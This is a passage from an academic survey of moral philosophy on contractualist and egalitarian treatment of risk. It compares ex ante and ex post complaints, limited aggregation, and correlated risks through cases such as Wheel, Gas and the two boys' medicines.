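An ex post contractualist might reply that we shouldn't judge each district's decision separately. Contractualists evaluate principles, which, as Suikkanen points out, are supposed to govern a range of cases. A principle that allows every district to release the chemical gives the worst-off Californian a 63 per cent chance of death, just as a decision by the state does. If the state's policy is unjustifiable, so is the principle behind the districts' decisions.

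This removes the inconsistency, but the ex post view may again forbid driving, along with flying and building bridges. A principle applies beyond California, and people may follow it for centuries, so somebody's death becomes practically certain. Defenders of the view then cannot reply that each separate decision affects only a small number of people.

The county problem depends on the risks being independent. If a single flaw in the chemical would kill either everyone who drank it or no one, the worst-off person's chance of death would be one in forty million in both Santa Barbara and the whole state, so it would not matter who made the decision.

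### Harm suffered and risk endured

Ex post contractualists such as Sune Holm have tried to avoid forbidding so much while keeping the victim's full complaint. Suikkanen attributes to Holm and Aaron James the point that activities such as flying also save lives. If so, a ban would have victims too, and their complaints might be as strong as those of people who die in crashes. This helps with transport, but not with Frick's vaccines, where the alternative to the riskier vaccine saves every child.

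Holm also answers Frick's Argument from the Single Person Case, according to which an unlucky child among a million has no more to object to than a child who takes the riskier vaccine alone. Holm separates the wrongness of an act from the wrongness of deciding to do it. The act is wrong because someone will die of it, so the single child might also have a full complaint if she dies. The cases differ in what we know when we decide. With a million children, we know that some will die, which is a reason to decide against the vaccine, whereas with one child we reasonably expect that she won't.

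The reply doesn't depend on the idea that another child would have died in the victim's place. That idea holds in Wheel, because the ball has to hit somebody. With independent doses, other children would almost certainly have died too, but one child's survival would not have endangered another.

Holm's distinction uncomfortably implies that a doctor could make the right decision for a single child and still turn out to have acted wrongly. It also leaves only the standard for decisions to guide choice. Steuwer argues that a contractualism that judged acts only by whether harm resulted could not help anyone choose under risk. Holm can agree, but he then needs a standard for decisions in cases like Guns, where a death is likely but not certain. Ex Post Discounting could serve as that standard.

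Whether victims keep a full complaint also matters when they later seek compensation. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) applies the ex ante and ex post views to the claims of people who, through no fault of their own, suffer severe and foreseeable harm from risky activities that greatly benefit society. He mainly criticises the ex ante view.

Suikkanen tries to combine the strengths of the two views. His "risk-acknowledging" ex post contractualism keeps the victim's complaint at full strength and adds a complaint about the risk that each person has had to live under. He borrows an illustration from James Lenman. If somebody plays Russian roulette on you and the gun does not fire, you can't complain that he shot you, but you can complain that he exposed you to a serious risk. If the gun does fire, you have both complaints. Contractualists who refuse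 to add up different people's complaints may still add up one person's, so the two combine. (Lenman's own synthesis is closer to the ex ante view. He would judge the act afterwards, but in the light of what the agent knew beforehand, so that improbable harms still count for less.)

In the vaccine case, a child who receives the paralysing vaccine can object to her paralysed leg and to having faced a certainty of paralysis. A child who dies after the riskier vaccine can object to his death and to having faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of it. If complaints about risk are strong enough, the first child's combined complaint is stronger than the second's, and an ex post contractualist can choose the riskier vaccine after all.

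Suikkanen gives no numbers, but the earlier scale indicates how strong these complaints would have to be. The paralysed child has lost 2. The child who dies has lost the 8 he would have had with a paralysed leg. If we measure a risk by its expected loss, the risks are worth 2 and 0.008, and w is the weight of a complaint about risk relative to one about actual harm, then the riskier vaccine wins only if

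2 + 2w > 8 + 0.008w

which requires w to be slightly more than 3. The certainty of paralysis would then have to count for three times as much as the paralysis itself.

That is hard to accept. Suikkanen acknowledges that his view might make shooting somebody at point-blank range "ever so slightly more wrong" than killing him in a game of Russian roulette, because the risk was greater. With a weight of 3, the difference is large. The victim of the point-blank shot has a complaint of 40 (10 + 30), while the victim of Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver has a complaint of 15 (10 + 5). Suikkanen could deny that complaints about risk grow in proportion to expected loss, but he would then have to explain how they do grow.

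He regards this flexibility as an advantage. By choosing suitable strengths for complaints about risk, we can find a version of his theory that fits any view about how many lesser harms should outweigh a graver one. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but because we choose those strengths to fit our verdicts about cases, the theory gives us little independent reason to trust those verdicts.

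Suikkanen considers more than risk in discussing Frick's trapped miner, Gareth. If the mine's owners spend the money on safety instead of rescuing him, Gareth can object both to his death and to being unable to rely on people's assurance to one another that they will help in an emergency. Better safety would have saved two of a hundred miners, but those two can't make the second objection, because they die in ordinary accidents. Suikkanen therefore thinks the owners should rescue Gareth. With a million miners, however, better safety would save 20,000 lives. A principle that always preferred rescue to prevention, even when so many more people would die, would expose everybody to serious danger throughout their lives. Somebody who died under it could object to that danger as well as to the fatal accident, and Suikkanen thinks these objections together could outweigh Gareth's. Frick had to appeal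 to a principle outside contractualism to reach the same verdict.

In all these comparisons, Suikkanen starts from an outcome in which someone has died. That is reasonable for a million children or a million miners, since some of them are practically certain to die. In Guns there is a 37 per cent chance that the only complaints will be forty million complaints about a tiny risk, and a 63 per cent chance that somebody will also have a complaint about being killed. To choose before the guns fire, we have to combine these possibilities. The obvious way is to discount the victim's complaint by the chance that there will be a victim, but Suikkanen thinks one of his theory's merits is that it never discounts a complaint about actual harm by how unlikely the harm was.

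## What happens to ex post complaints when all live or die together?

Ex Post Discounting, the rule Steuwer offers ex post contractualists, gives the worst-off Californian a complaint of 10 in Wheel and about 6.3 in Guns. Either complaint outweighs Bob Johnson's complaint against losing his leg. In Gas, the rule gives her almost no complaint.

Either the gas stays harmless and everyone survives, or it turns toxic and everyone dies. So the worst-off Californian, the second worst-off and the forty-millionth all have the same one in forty million chance of death, and each has a complaint of 10 × 1/40,000,000, or 0.00000025. Charlotte Williams had the same complaint on the ex ante view. For somebody with forty years left to live, the expected loss is about half a minute. Unless the Californians may add their complaints together, the government should therefore release the gas and spare Bob's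 leg, as on the ex ante view.

### Why the two views coincide

In Gas, as in Wheel and Guns, the chances of death at all the ranks add up to the expected number of deaths, which is one. Correlation changes only how this total is divided among the ranks. In Wheel, the first rank has all of it, whereas in Gas each of the forty million ranks has a one in forty million chance of death, which is also each person's individual risk.

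The worst-off person's chance of death is at least as high as Charlotte's, since somebody dies in every outcome in which Charlotte does. Under perfect correlation the two chances are equal, because nobody dies unless Charlotte does too.

The tie-breaking rule leads to the same conclusion. Californians tie with one another in both outcomes of Gas, so if we break ties alphabetically, their ranking is the same whether or not the gas kills them. "The worst-off Californian" then refers to the same person in both outcomes. Steuwer calls such a description a rigid designator. In Wheel, the phrase refers to a different person in each outcome, but in Gas it is just another name for one particular resident, whose complaint the ex ante view had already counted.

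Partial correlation also causes trouble. Suppose a hazard has a 1 in m chance of killing a randomly chosen group of m Californians, and otherwise kills nobody. For any m, each resident's risk is one in forty million and the expected number of deaths is one. Wheel is the case where m is one, and Gas is the case where m is forty million. The worst-off Californian's complaint is 10/m, so it is weaker than Bob's whenever m is greater than five.

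Limited aggregation only moves the boundary. If complaints may be added up when each is at least a tenth as strong as Bob's, those in a group of fifty, at 0.2 each, just qualify and together easily outweigh his. In a group of fifty-one, none qualifies and Bob keeps his leg. So a larger possible disaster is easier to justify than a smaller one with the same expected toll.

In a second article, *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, Steuwer (2021) weighs such a risk against many people's sore throats. If we consider only the complaint that someone or other could raise, and that complaint is too weak to be relevant to a sore throat, we should cure the sore throats no matter how many people the risk would kill. He thinks this approach overlooks how objectionable the worst case is to everyone in it.

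### Equal expected losses

Steuwer thinks ex post contractualists should also accept a principle he calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Under this principle, we should treat two cases alike if they have the same expected losses and differ only in how the losses are distributed across possible outcomes.

The argument for it is his reply to Tadros, that the second person to die loses no less than the first. If each death counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss is 10 in all three patterns of risk for Ann and Ben. When one coin toss decides which of them dies, exactly one death is certain. When each has a separate toss, the expected loss is ½ × 10 + ¼ × 20. When a single toss decides whether both die, it is ½ × 20. The chance that both die rises from each pattern to the next, but the chance that neither dies rises by the same amount, so the expected loss doesn't change.

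Tadros rejects the equality and would choose the separate tosses over the single toss that must kill one of the pair. His case doesn't include a toss that kills both or neither, but his reasoning applies to one. If he claims only that there is a special reason to avoid definite harm, that reason counts against the single toss that must kill one but does not rank the other two patterns. His supporting claim, that two deaths are not twice as hard to justify as one, does rank them. Suppose one death counts as 10 and two deaths count as 15 instead of 20. The toss that must kill one then scores 10, the separate tosses score 8.75, and the toss that kills both or neither scores 7.5, so the last is the easiest to justify.

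Even so, this doesn't justify the verdict about Gas. If every death after the first counted for half as much, the gas would still score about 5, more than Bob's 2, since one forty-millionth of nearly forty million half-weighted deaths is half a death. If complaints aren't added together, Ex Post Discounting gives the further 39,999,999 deaths no weight, which is a far more extreme view than the one Tadros defends.

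Steuwer's two principles therefore conflict. If the government may not use the wheel, and equal expected losses require equal treatment, it may not release the gas either. But under Ex Post Discounting, no complaint against the gas is worth more than half a minute of somebody's life. The Californians could outweigh Bob only if their complaints were added together, and that would put Bob in the position of Jones in the transmitter room and the Californians in that of the football fans. An ex post contractualist could restore consistency by permitting the wheel as well as the gas, but preventing the death in Wheel was a large part of the reason for taking the ex post view.

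### Multiplying the complaint

The most direct remedy is to multiply each complaint by the number of people who share it. An anonymous reviewer suggested this amendment to Steuwer. We first discount the complaint at each rank as before, then multiply it by the number of equally affected ranks. In Gas, this gives 0.00000025 × 40,000,000 = 10, so Bob should lose his leg.

Steuwer traces the idea to an unpublished paper in which Scanlon suggests that complaints remain individual but that numbers can affect whether it is reasonable to reject a principle. Véronique Munoz-Dardé had earlier proposed a limit to what anyone can reasonably demand of others, so even the person with the strongest complaint may not be entitled to insist on it. On this approach, Bob has the strongest complaint, but he could not reasonably press it against forty million people.

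Steuwer objects that if the number of Californians can make Bob's insistence unreasonable, the millions of viewers should make Jones's insistence unreasonable too, and the match should go on while he suffers. The proposal thus allows the kind of adding up of different people's claims that contractualists wanted to rule out.

Multiplying complaints also fails to treat all equal losses equally. In Guns, no two ranks are equally affected, so no complaint is multiplied and the strongest stays at 6.3, while Wheel and Gas both come to 10. To close that gap, we would have to add up complaints of different strengths, which would make the multiplication redundant.

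Scanlon's more recent position, on which a viewer's momentary enjoyment isn't relevant to relieving Jones's agony, would exclude the football fans' complaints. But it helps the Californians only if their tiny risks are relevant to Bob's leg. Since their complaints are no stronger than those of many football fans, the difference has to lie in the kind of complaint, not its strength.

### A different kind of complaint

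Perhaps any risk of death, however small, is serious because the person could lose her life. Forty million complaints of that kind could then outweigh a lost leg, even though no number of complaints about missing football could outweigh torture. Steuwer gives three reasons against treating the two kinds of complaint differently.

Ex ante contractualists could also say that heavily discounted risks of death are never trivial. They could then add up these risks in Wheel too, and protect the Californians without appealing to a victim whom nobody can identify. This would remove a main reason for adopting the ex post view. It is a good objection to remaining an ex post contractualist, though not to the idea that small risks of death are special.

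In the next objection, Steuwer supposes that missing fifteen minutes of the match is exactly as bad as a one in forty million risk of death. If we can spare either one viewer or one person at risk, we should be indifferent. If two people are at risk, we should protect them. But if a million viewers would miss the match and only one person is at risk, we should surely spare the viewers, since otherwise we would give tiny risks far too much importance. So the viewers' complaints may be added up against small risks. A large enough audience could then outweigh forty million such risks, which amount to one expected death, even though no audience could outweigh one identified person who would certainly die. The proposal therefore fails to secure equal treatment for equal losses, which was its purpose.

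Steuwer's last objection adapts Frances Kamm's Sore Throat case. We can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks that something as minor as a sore throat should not determine who lives. Suppose instead that one of the two people needs an ambulance, which has a minute chance of killing a bystander. If risks of death always count, we would have to save the person who doesn't need the ambulance. Steuwer finds this no better than choosing on the basis of a sore throat. He concludes that complaints of equal strength should be equally relevant, whatever kind of harm they concern.

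That case is less decisive than it looks. Anyone who would have tossed a coin between the two patients will share his reaction, but someone who thinks any respectable reason can break a tie might count the bystander's safety as such a reason.

### Accepting the gas

The remaining option is to let the government release the gas. An ex post contractualist could point out that the gas will almost certainly kill nobody, so if Bob gives up his leg, he will almost certainly lose it for nothing. In Wheel, giving up his leg would at least prevent a death, even if there would never be a fact about whose death it prevented.

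Steuwer thinks ex post contractualists are left with this option, and that it has two drawbacks. They have to give up the plausible claim that a death matters equally however many others die, since the risk of a first death would count for more than the risk of any further one. They also become biased against statistical lives, which is what they usually accuse ex ante contractualists of. They would take Bob's leg to save one Californian who was certain to die, but not to prevent the one death that the gas causes on average. The two theories would then differ only in the degree of this bias.

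Steuwer accepts some bias himself. His objective ex ante view permits the wheel even if it drops ten balls and is sure to kill ten people. But he compares contractualism with a system of rights, which most philosophers think we may override to avert a moral catastrophe. He allows that at some number of statistical victims we should depart from what contractualism requires. If that threshold concerns expected deaths, a shared risk can reach it as easily as independent risks can.

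Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, denies that one model of risk should fit every case. He applies the ex ante model where people's claims do not conflict. Gas would be such a case if the Californians themselves benefited from it, because they would share both the benefit and the danger. But Bob's interests conflict with theirs, so their agreement with one another doesn't settle the matter.

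### Adding complaints outcome by outcome

Under Ex Post Discounting, we first discount each person's complaint and then check whether the results may be added. Reversing the order gives a very different answer when everyone lives or dies together. In the outcome where the gas turns toxic, forty million people each have a complaint of 10. These complaints are all serious enough to count against a lost leg, so we may add them, which gives 400 million. Discounting this total by one in forty million gives 10, compared with about 2 for Bob.

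Steuwer examines this approach in his article on uncertain rescues. He writes of claims to be rescued, but a strong claim means that a person would have a strong complaint if we refused. He thinks the approach solves the problem of correlated risks but faces problems about which complaints may be added together.

Suppose we decide which complaints are relevant within each outcome separately. Anne is trapped in a mine, and we can either rescue her or cure a great many sore throats. There is a small chance, say one in a thousand, that she will be dead when we arrive. If she is alive, the sore throats are irrelevant. If she is dead, she has no complaint, and the sore throats count because nothing more serious competes with them. If Anne would lose 10 by dying and each sufferer loses 0.001 from a sore throat, Anne's discounted complaint is 9.99 and each sufferer's is 0.000001, so ten million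 sufferers outweigh her. No real rescue is certain to succeed, so limited aggregation would hardly ever protect anybody.

The difficulty is worse in Gas, where almost certainly nobody will die. Just over ten thousand sore throats would justify releasing the gas, but no number of them would justify spinning the wheel, because the wheel kills someone in every outcome. So correlation still affects the verdict when the competing harms are trivial, although it no longer does in the choice about Bob's leg.

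Suppose instead that a complaint has to be relevant to the strongest complaint in any possible outcome. Then we would have to look for Anne even if she is almost certainly dead, and even if this meant leaving any number of people in moderate chronic pain. We could avoid this by discounting complaints by their probability before comparing them. But suppose there is an even chance that one of ten thousand people on a sinking ship is still alive, and otherwise none is. Each person's complaint would then be discounted to 1/20,000 of its strength, and may be too weak to count against a small benefit to a large group, although a single identified person with an even chance of being alive would have priority. Discounting would also undo the result in Gas, where each complaint would shrink to 0.00000025 before it was compared with Bob's. Steuwer takes these failures to favour an ex ante form of limited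 aggregation.

Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* presents a more elaborate version of the outcome-by-outcome rule. Steuwer reports that Lazar eventually rejects this version in favour of a hybrid. Steuwer thinks the hybrid inherits some of the version's problems because it still contains it.

Lazar's starting point is less individualistic than contractualism. He thinks that whether an interest deserves protection depends on whether its owner would have to give it up for others. A person must put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, but she doesn't have to give up her legs. He adds that what someone must give up can depend on a group of relevant interests taken together. So Bob might have to give up his leg for forty million Californians even if he wouldn't have to for any one of them.

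Lazar sets four conditions for a theory of limited aggregation under risk. First, many small individual risks should be able to outweigh a large one when the possible harms are serious enough relative to one another. For example, critics of limited aggregation would say that if more than five million people each face a one in ten million risk of death, we should protect them before one person who faces a risk of one half, and Lazar wants to accommodate this. Second, lesser harms should not add up against a high individual risk of a much graver harm. Third, lesser harms may add up against a low risk of a much graver harm, since otherwise nobody could take a headache pill before driving. Fourth, this may remain permissible over a long series of choices, even when someone will very likely die. For example, we plant trees beside roads because they look nice, even though a car will eventually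 hit one.

These conditions all concern the seriousness of the possible harms and the risks to individuals. None of them requires the forty million risks in Gas to count for less because they depend on a single event.

### Francis's case for the many

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that ex post complaints should not count for less when all live or die together. He imagines a one in ten thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed, while a hundred Texans face certain death. We can remove the risk to New York or save the Texans, but not both. The expected number of deaths is 800 in New York and 100 in Texas.

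On the standard ex ante view, we should save the Texans, because each New Yorker's risk is too small to be relevant to certain death. The same is true on the usual ex post views, because there is only a one in ten thousand chance that anyone in New York will die. Francis mentions Otsuka as a possible exception among ex post theorists, because Otsuka once wrote that what matters is the expected number of people who would suffer a harm.

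Francis's own argument starts with a different danger to the same New Yorkers. A lottery will pick exactly 800 of the eight million, who will die unless we save them. We can instead save one Californian, Ted, who otherwise faces certain death. Each New Yorker again has a one in ten thousand risk, but Francis thinks it obvious that we should save the 800. If we accept limited aggregation, this must be because their complaints are relevant to Ted's.

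He next appeals to what he calls the Individualist Restriction on Claims. The strength and relevance of one person's complaint must not depend on how many equally strong complaints it competes with, provided there is at least one, or on whether other people's complaints can be satisfied along with it. Each New Yorker's complaint must therefore stay relevant both if she is the only person in the lottery and if a single event will kill either all eight million or nobody. So the New Yorkers may add up their complaints, and we should leave the Texans.

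The restriction extends the argument from separate fates to a shared one. An ex post contractualist can reject it, but Francis argues that rejecting it means abandoning the separateness of persons. He supposes that ninety-nine million people each hold one of a hundred million lottery tickets, and that one ticket will be drawn and kill its holder, if it has one. We can either stop the lottery or prevent ninety-nine million other people from each breaking a finger. There is a 99 per cent chance that someone will die, so ex post contractualists should say that the broken fingers are irrelevant.

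If Bill is the only person with a ticket, the broken fingers clearly count. We may drive somebody with a broken finger to hospital, even though driving imposes a similar risk on pedestrians. Bill's own risk is the same in both lotteries, so if the fingers stop counting when other people receive tickets, either his complaint has gained strength from theirs or there is a further strong complaint that belongs to none of the ticket holders. Francis thinks neither is compatible with treating people as separate individuals.

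When everyone lives or dies together, by contrast, the ex post view treats one person and forty million alike, because adding people to the shared risk doesn't change the chance that someone dies. It then has the opposite fault of giving no extra weight to protecting more people.

Francis has to explain how a tiny risk of death can be relevant to certain death without also making broken fingers irrelevant. He argues that philosophers have wrongly assumed that a single measure of a complaint's strength determines three things: its weight when added to others, its capacity to stay relevant when it competes with a graver complaint, and its capacity to make slighter complaints irrelevant. On his view, a person's expected loss determines her complaint's weight and its power to exclude others, but the worst harm she might suffer determines whether it stays relevant.

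In Gas, each Californian might die, so her complaint is relevant to Bob's. Its weight is only 0.00000025, but forty million such complaints add up to 10, which outweighs his 2. The calculation uses only each person's own prospects, so it gives the same result in Wheel and Guns. Francis's view therefore satisfies Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss in all three cases. He also develops into a theory what Steuwer had raised as an objection, the suggestion that an ex ante contractualist could treat small risks of death as special.

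His rule has a loophole if we apply it literally. Some football fan might have a one in a billion chance of dying from the shock of missing a goal. The worst that could happen to her is death, so her complaint is relevant to Jones's, and her annoyance counts along with her risk. If the same is true of every fan, the complaints of enough fans could justify leaving Jones in agony. Francis could close the loophole by assessing each possible harm separately, so that a fan's risk of death counted but her annoyance did not. Steuwer's ambulance case would still be a problem, since the bystander's tiny risk is relevant and would decide which patient lives.

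The rules differ most clearly when we set Wheel and Gas first against Bob's leg and then against ten million sore throats costing 0.001 each:

| Rule | Wheel or Bob's leg | Gas or Bob's leg | Wheel or sore throats | Gas or sore throats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ex ante limited aggregation | Spare the leg | Spare the leg | Cure the throats | Cure the throats |
| Ex Post Discounting with limited aggregation | Protect California | Spare the leg | Protect California | Cure the throats |
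| Adding within each outcome | Protect California | Protect California | Protect California | Cure the throats |
| Francis's view | Protect California | Protect California | Cure the throats | Cure the throats |

Two of these rules let the Californians' correlated complaints count together against Bob, and only Francis's also treats Wheel and Gas alike in both comparisons. The drawback, shown in the third column, is that his rule would let someone die under the wheel to cure enough sore throats.

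### Trivial harms and unnamed victims

Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that results like this, which arise in cases of risk, show that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. Francis attributes two closely related arguments to him. First, it would be bizarre to give an identified person's life absolute priority over migraines, yet prevent migraines instead of saving a life when we cannot identify whose life it is. Second, a theory that did so would fail to capture the conviction that led people to limited aggregation, which is that no number of migraines is worse than a death.

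Francis replies that the conviction is weaker when nobody in particular is doomed. His example is in-flight entertainment systems. Outdoor air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and the market for these systems is between 0.003 and 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Francis admits that the true figure could be quite different, but it is very probably at least one. It is not obvious that we should therefore stop making them. If production instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would be much stronger.

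The example shows that many of us do react differently, but not that we are right to. We may do so partly because it is hard to connect any death from air pollution with a film on an aeroplane. In Wheel, the connection is plain, and the policy is much harder to accept than an entertainment system. The government would spin the wheel knowing that it would kill a Californian, and would justify this by the number of sore throats cured.

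Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies to Horton on different grounds, arguing that the challenge doesn't depend on risk because exactly similar arguments apply when every outcome is certain. He traces the challenge to a conflict between limited aggregation and some principles about choices made over time, and he rejects those principles. If he is right, Horton's argument gives us no special reason to doubt that people may add up small risks of death. Wu's reply would not make Francis's verdict about the sore throats easier to accept, because that verdict concerns a single choice.

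Francis accepts that some readers will still think we must prevent a death in such cases, however many trivial harms we could prevent instead. He suggests that they should give up the Individualist Restriction and find another explanation for why headaches cannot outweigh a death. They could then no longer rely on his argument about New York, because without the restriction, a complaint that counts when a lottery picks 800 victims might not count when all eight million people live or die together.

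## Why do ex post egalitarians treat a shared fate differently?

Ex post egalitarians judge a risky option by how equally it distributes well-being in each possible outcome. If everyone lives or dies together, nobody ends up worse off than anyone else, so egalitarians have less to object to than when the same individual risks kill some people and spare others. Ex post contractualists are also more lenient towards shared risks, as we saw in Gas, but this is an awkward by-product of the way they discount complaints, whereas egalitarians are more lenient because they object to unequal outcomes.

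Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that an option with better prospects for everyone can still be the wrong choice, contrary to ex ante Pareto. They start with the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms of testing modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Yet screening would have considerably helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

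### Two medicines for Adam and Bill

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve then consider a simpler case. Adam and Bill are ten years old and will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can produce only one of two medicines and must give the same one to both. The first leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment, at a well-being of 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second gives one boy full sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65. Each boy has an even chance of full sight under the second medicine, so his expected well-being is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65, or 0.825.

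The second medicine is therefore better for each boy in expectation. Teresa can't object that it is too much of a gamble for a child, because the scale already accounts for the risk. One prospect has a higher expected value than another only if an ideally rational guardian, thinking of nobody but that child, would prefer it.

Suppose, however, that Teresa knew that the second medicine would leave Adam at 1 and Bill at 0.65. The boys' total well-being would be 1.65, compared with 1.6 under the first medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should still choose the first, because it matters more to raise Bill from 0.65 to 0.8 than to raise Adam from 0.8 to 1. They assume this without trying to prove it, so a utilitarian, who would disagree, would not be persuaded by the rest of the argument. The assumption is fairly modest, though, because they do not claim that every gain to the worst off,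 however small, outweighs every gain in total well-being.

If Teresa doesn't know which boy will do badly, she could choose the second medicine and tell each boy that she did the best she could for him given what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve distrust this justification because it appeals to the approval of guardians who lack information. If Teresa knew that Bill would do badly but his guardian did not, the guardian's approval would not justify her choice to Bill. If nobody knew but Teresa could easily find out, she should do so, and her ignorance would not excuse her if she didn't.

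Teresa cannot find out which boy would do badly on the second medicine, because the chances are even and nobody can predict the outcome. But she can work out what she would do if she knew. One boy's fully informed guardian would favour the second medicine and the other's would oppose it. Teresa would side with the boy who was going to do badly, so she would choose the first medicine whichever boy that was.

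According to the Principle of Full Information, if we know that we would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, we should rank them that way before we know which state is actual. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend the principle to ties. If we would prefer the first option in some states and be indifferent in the rest, we should choose the first. If we would be indifferent in every state, we should be indifferent now.

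The principle does not imply that ignorance is always bad. Watching a boat race may be enjoyable only if you don't know who will win. When you decide whether to watch it or go for a run, you should compare the run with watching in ignorance, first supposing that Oxford wins and then supposing that Cambridge does. Similarly, if an equal chance of full sight makes it less unfair to end up at 0.65, Teresa should include that in her description of the outcomes, and she might then prefer the second medicine.

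Another, less direct argument against ex ante Pareto comes from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If we accept the principle and choose by maximising the expected value of some measure of social welfare, that measure must give each person's well-being a fixed weight, however badly off she is. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off must therefore reject either ex ante Pareto or the maximising rule. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's own argument relies on a weaker assumption than the maximising rule, namely that if Teresa would make the same choice in every state, she should make it now.

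### One coin for both boys

Now suppose the second medicine works for both boys or for neither. Both end up at 1 or both end up at 0.65, depending on a single coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second medicine, opposite fates | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |
| Second medicine, shared fate | Adam 1, Bill 1 | Adam 0.65, Bill 0.65 | 0.825 |

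Neither boy's prospects have changed. But if Teresa knew the coin would land heads, she would now choose the second medicine, and if she knew it would land tails, the first. Since the right choice depends on the toss, the Principle of Full Information doesn't determine what she should do.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument implies nothing about cases in which only one person's interests are at stake or everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would again want the second medicine on heads and the first on tails. In *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012) go further and accept that we may follow people's expected interests when everyone in a gamble will end up equally well off, if we leave aside the rest of the world. They therefore accept ex ante Pareto for shared fates, though they reject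 it for opposite ones.

If each boy had his own coin, the risks would be independent, and there would be a one in four chance that both regained full sight. Teresa would prefer the second medicine in that case, so the principle gives no answer here either. With twenty children and twenty coins, the chance that all of them do well is only about one in a million, but this is still enough to stop the principle from applying. Reibetanz's restricted view had the same weakness, since the possibility that a coin might land on its edge could change its conclusion. The problem also affects the mammogram decision, because one woman's cancer is little evidence about a stranger's, and so there is a minute chance that screening would have helped none of them.

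To judge independent risks, an egalitarian has to value each possible outcome, taking its inequality into account, and then average these values, weighted by probability, as one of Fleurbaey's formulas does. Two separate tosses give the boys an even chance of sharing a fate and an even chance of opposite fates. An egalitarian who averages this way should therefore rate the separate tosses halfway between the version of the second medicine that guarantees a shared fate and the version that guarantees opposite fates.

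### Gains and losses within one life

One argument against shared gambles fails, but that doesn't show that we may take them. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve give a positive reason for permitting them, using choices that a parent has to make.

Cathy is a healthy teenager with an even chance of developing a serious disability. Her parent must move permanently either to the city, which has specialist doctors, or to a suburb with open spaces and excellent schools. In the city, her lifetime well-being will be 60 if she stays healthy and 39 if she becomes disabled. In the suburb, it will be 70 or 30. Her expected well-being is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, so a parent who thinks only of Cathy has reason to choose the suburb. If she becomes disabled after they move there, her parent can truthfully tell her that the choice was for her sake, because she was also the one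 who would have benefited if she had stayed healthy.

Suppose instead that the parent has two children, one who will certainly be healthy and one who will certainly be disabled, and that the four numbers are the same. The suburb now gives the healthy child 10 more and the disabled child 9 less than the city. The parent can't tell the disabled child that the suburb was a good bet for him, since only his sister could have gained from it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the family should move to the city.

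Their next two cases combine these features. In the first, one of two children will become disabled, and each has an even chance of being that child. The suburb is in each child's expected interest, as it was in Cathy's. But Otsuka and Voorhoeve favour the city, because the child who turns out to be healthy would gain from the suburb at the expense of a sibling who is worse off either way. In the second, either both children will become disabled or neither will. Each child's prospects are the same as before, but whatever is good for one is now good for the other, and neither will end up worse off than the other. The suburb is therefore the better choice on the egalitarian view they defend.

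Not everyone who cares about the badly off will accept this difference. Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the lower the absolute level from which a person starts, regardless of how anyone else is doing. Let v(x) be the moral value of a life at level x. If a prioritarian prefers the first medicine when she knows which boy will do badly, it must be because

2v(0.8) > v(1) + v(0.65)

On the most common version of the view, which maximises expected moral value, she must also prefer the first medicine when the boys share a fate. An even chance of 2v(1) or 2v(0.65) has an expected value of v(1) + v(0.65), so the inequality is the same. Dividing both sides by two gives the inequality for Adam alone, so she must choose the first medicine for him too, even though the second is better for him and no one else is involved.

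Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) had already argued against prioritarianism on such grounds in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. Porter (2012) replies in *In Defence of the Priority View* that even if prioritarianism disregards the unity of a person's life, this does not straightforwardly count against it as a theory of distributive justice. Much therefore depends on our judgement about the case of one child. Someone who thinks Cathy's parent should choose the city, against her expected interests, has no obvious reason to treat two children who share a fate differently from one child.

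### Gambles with everyone's life

The same contrast arises when the possible loss is death. Suppose ten patients each have a paralysed leg and a well-being of 8 out of 10. A treatment can cure them, but it gives each a one in ten chance of death, which counts as 0. Each patient's expected well-being with the treatment is 9.

If the treatment always kills exactly one of the ten patients, that patient loses 8 and the other nine each gain 2. If we would not let a known patient die to cure nine others of a paralysed leg, then under the Principle of Full Information we should not give the treatment, even though all ten patients would want it. Someone who would let the known patient die can consistently give it.

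Now suppose the treatment has a 90 per cent chance of curing everyone and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is still one, but no patient can die while others benefit. Each patient risks her life for the sake of her own leg, much as she might if she were the only patient. On Otsuka and Voorhoeve's view, we should give the treatment because it sacrifices nobody for anyone else.

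But the patients must share the possible benefit as well as the danger. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey describe two children who both have a well-being of 0.8. In one version, Albert has an even chance of rising to 1 and an even chance of losing some amount *l*, while the other child is unaffected. In the other, Albert runs the same risk of loss, but the other child has the chance of the gain. Whether the gain or the loss occurs, the final distribution is equally unequal in both versions. But exposing Albert to the risk is much harder to justify in the second, because he would bear it entirely for the other child's sake. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that egalitarians must look beyond final outcomes, either to inequalities in people's prospects or to the strength of their competing claims.

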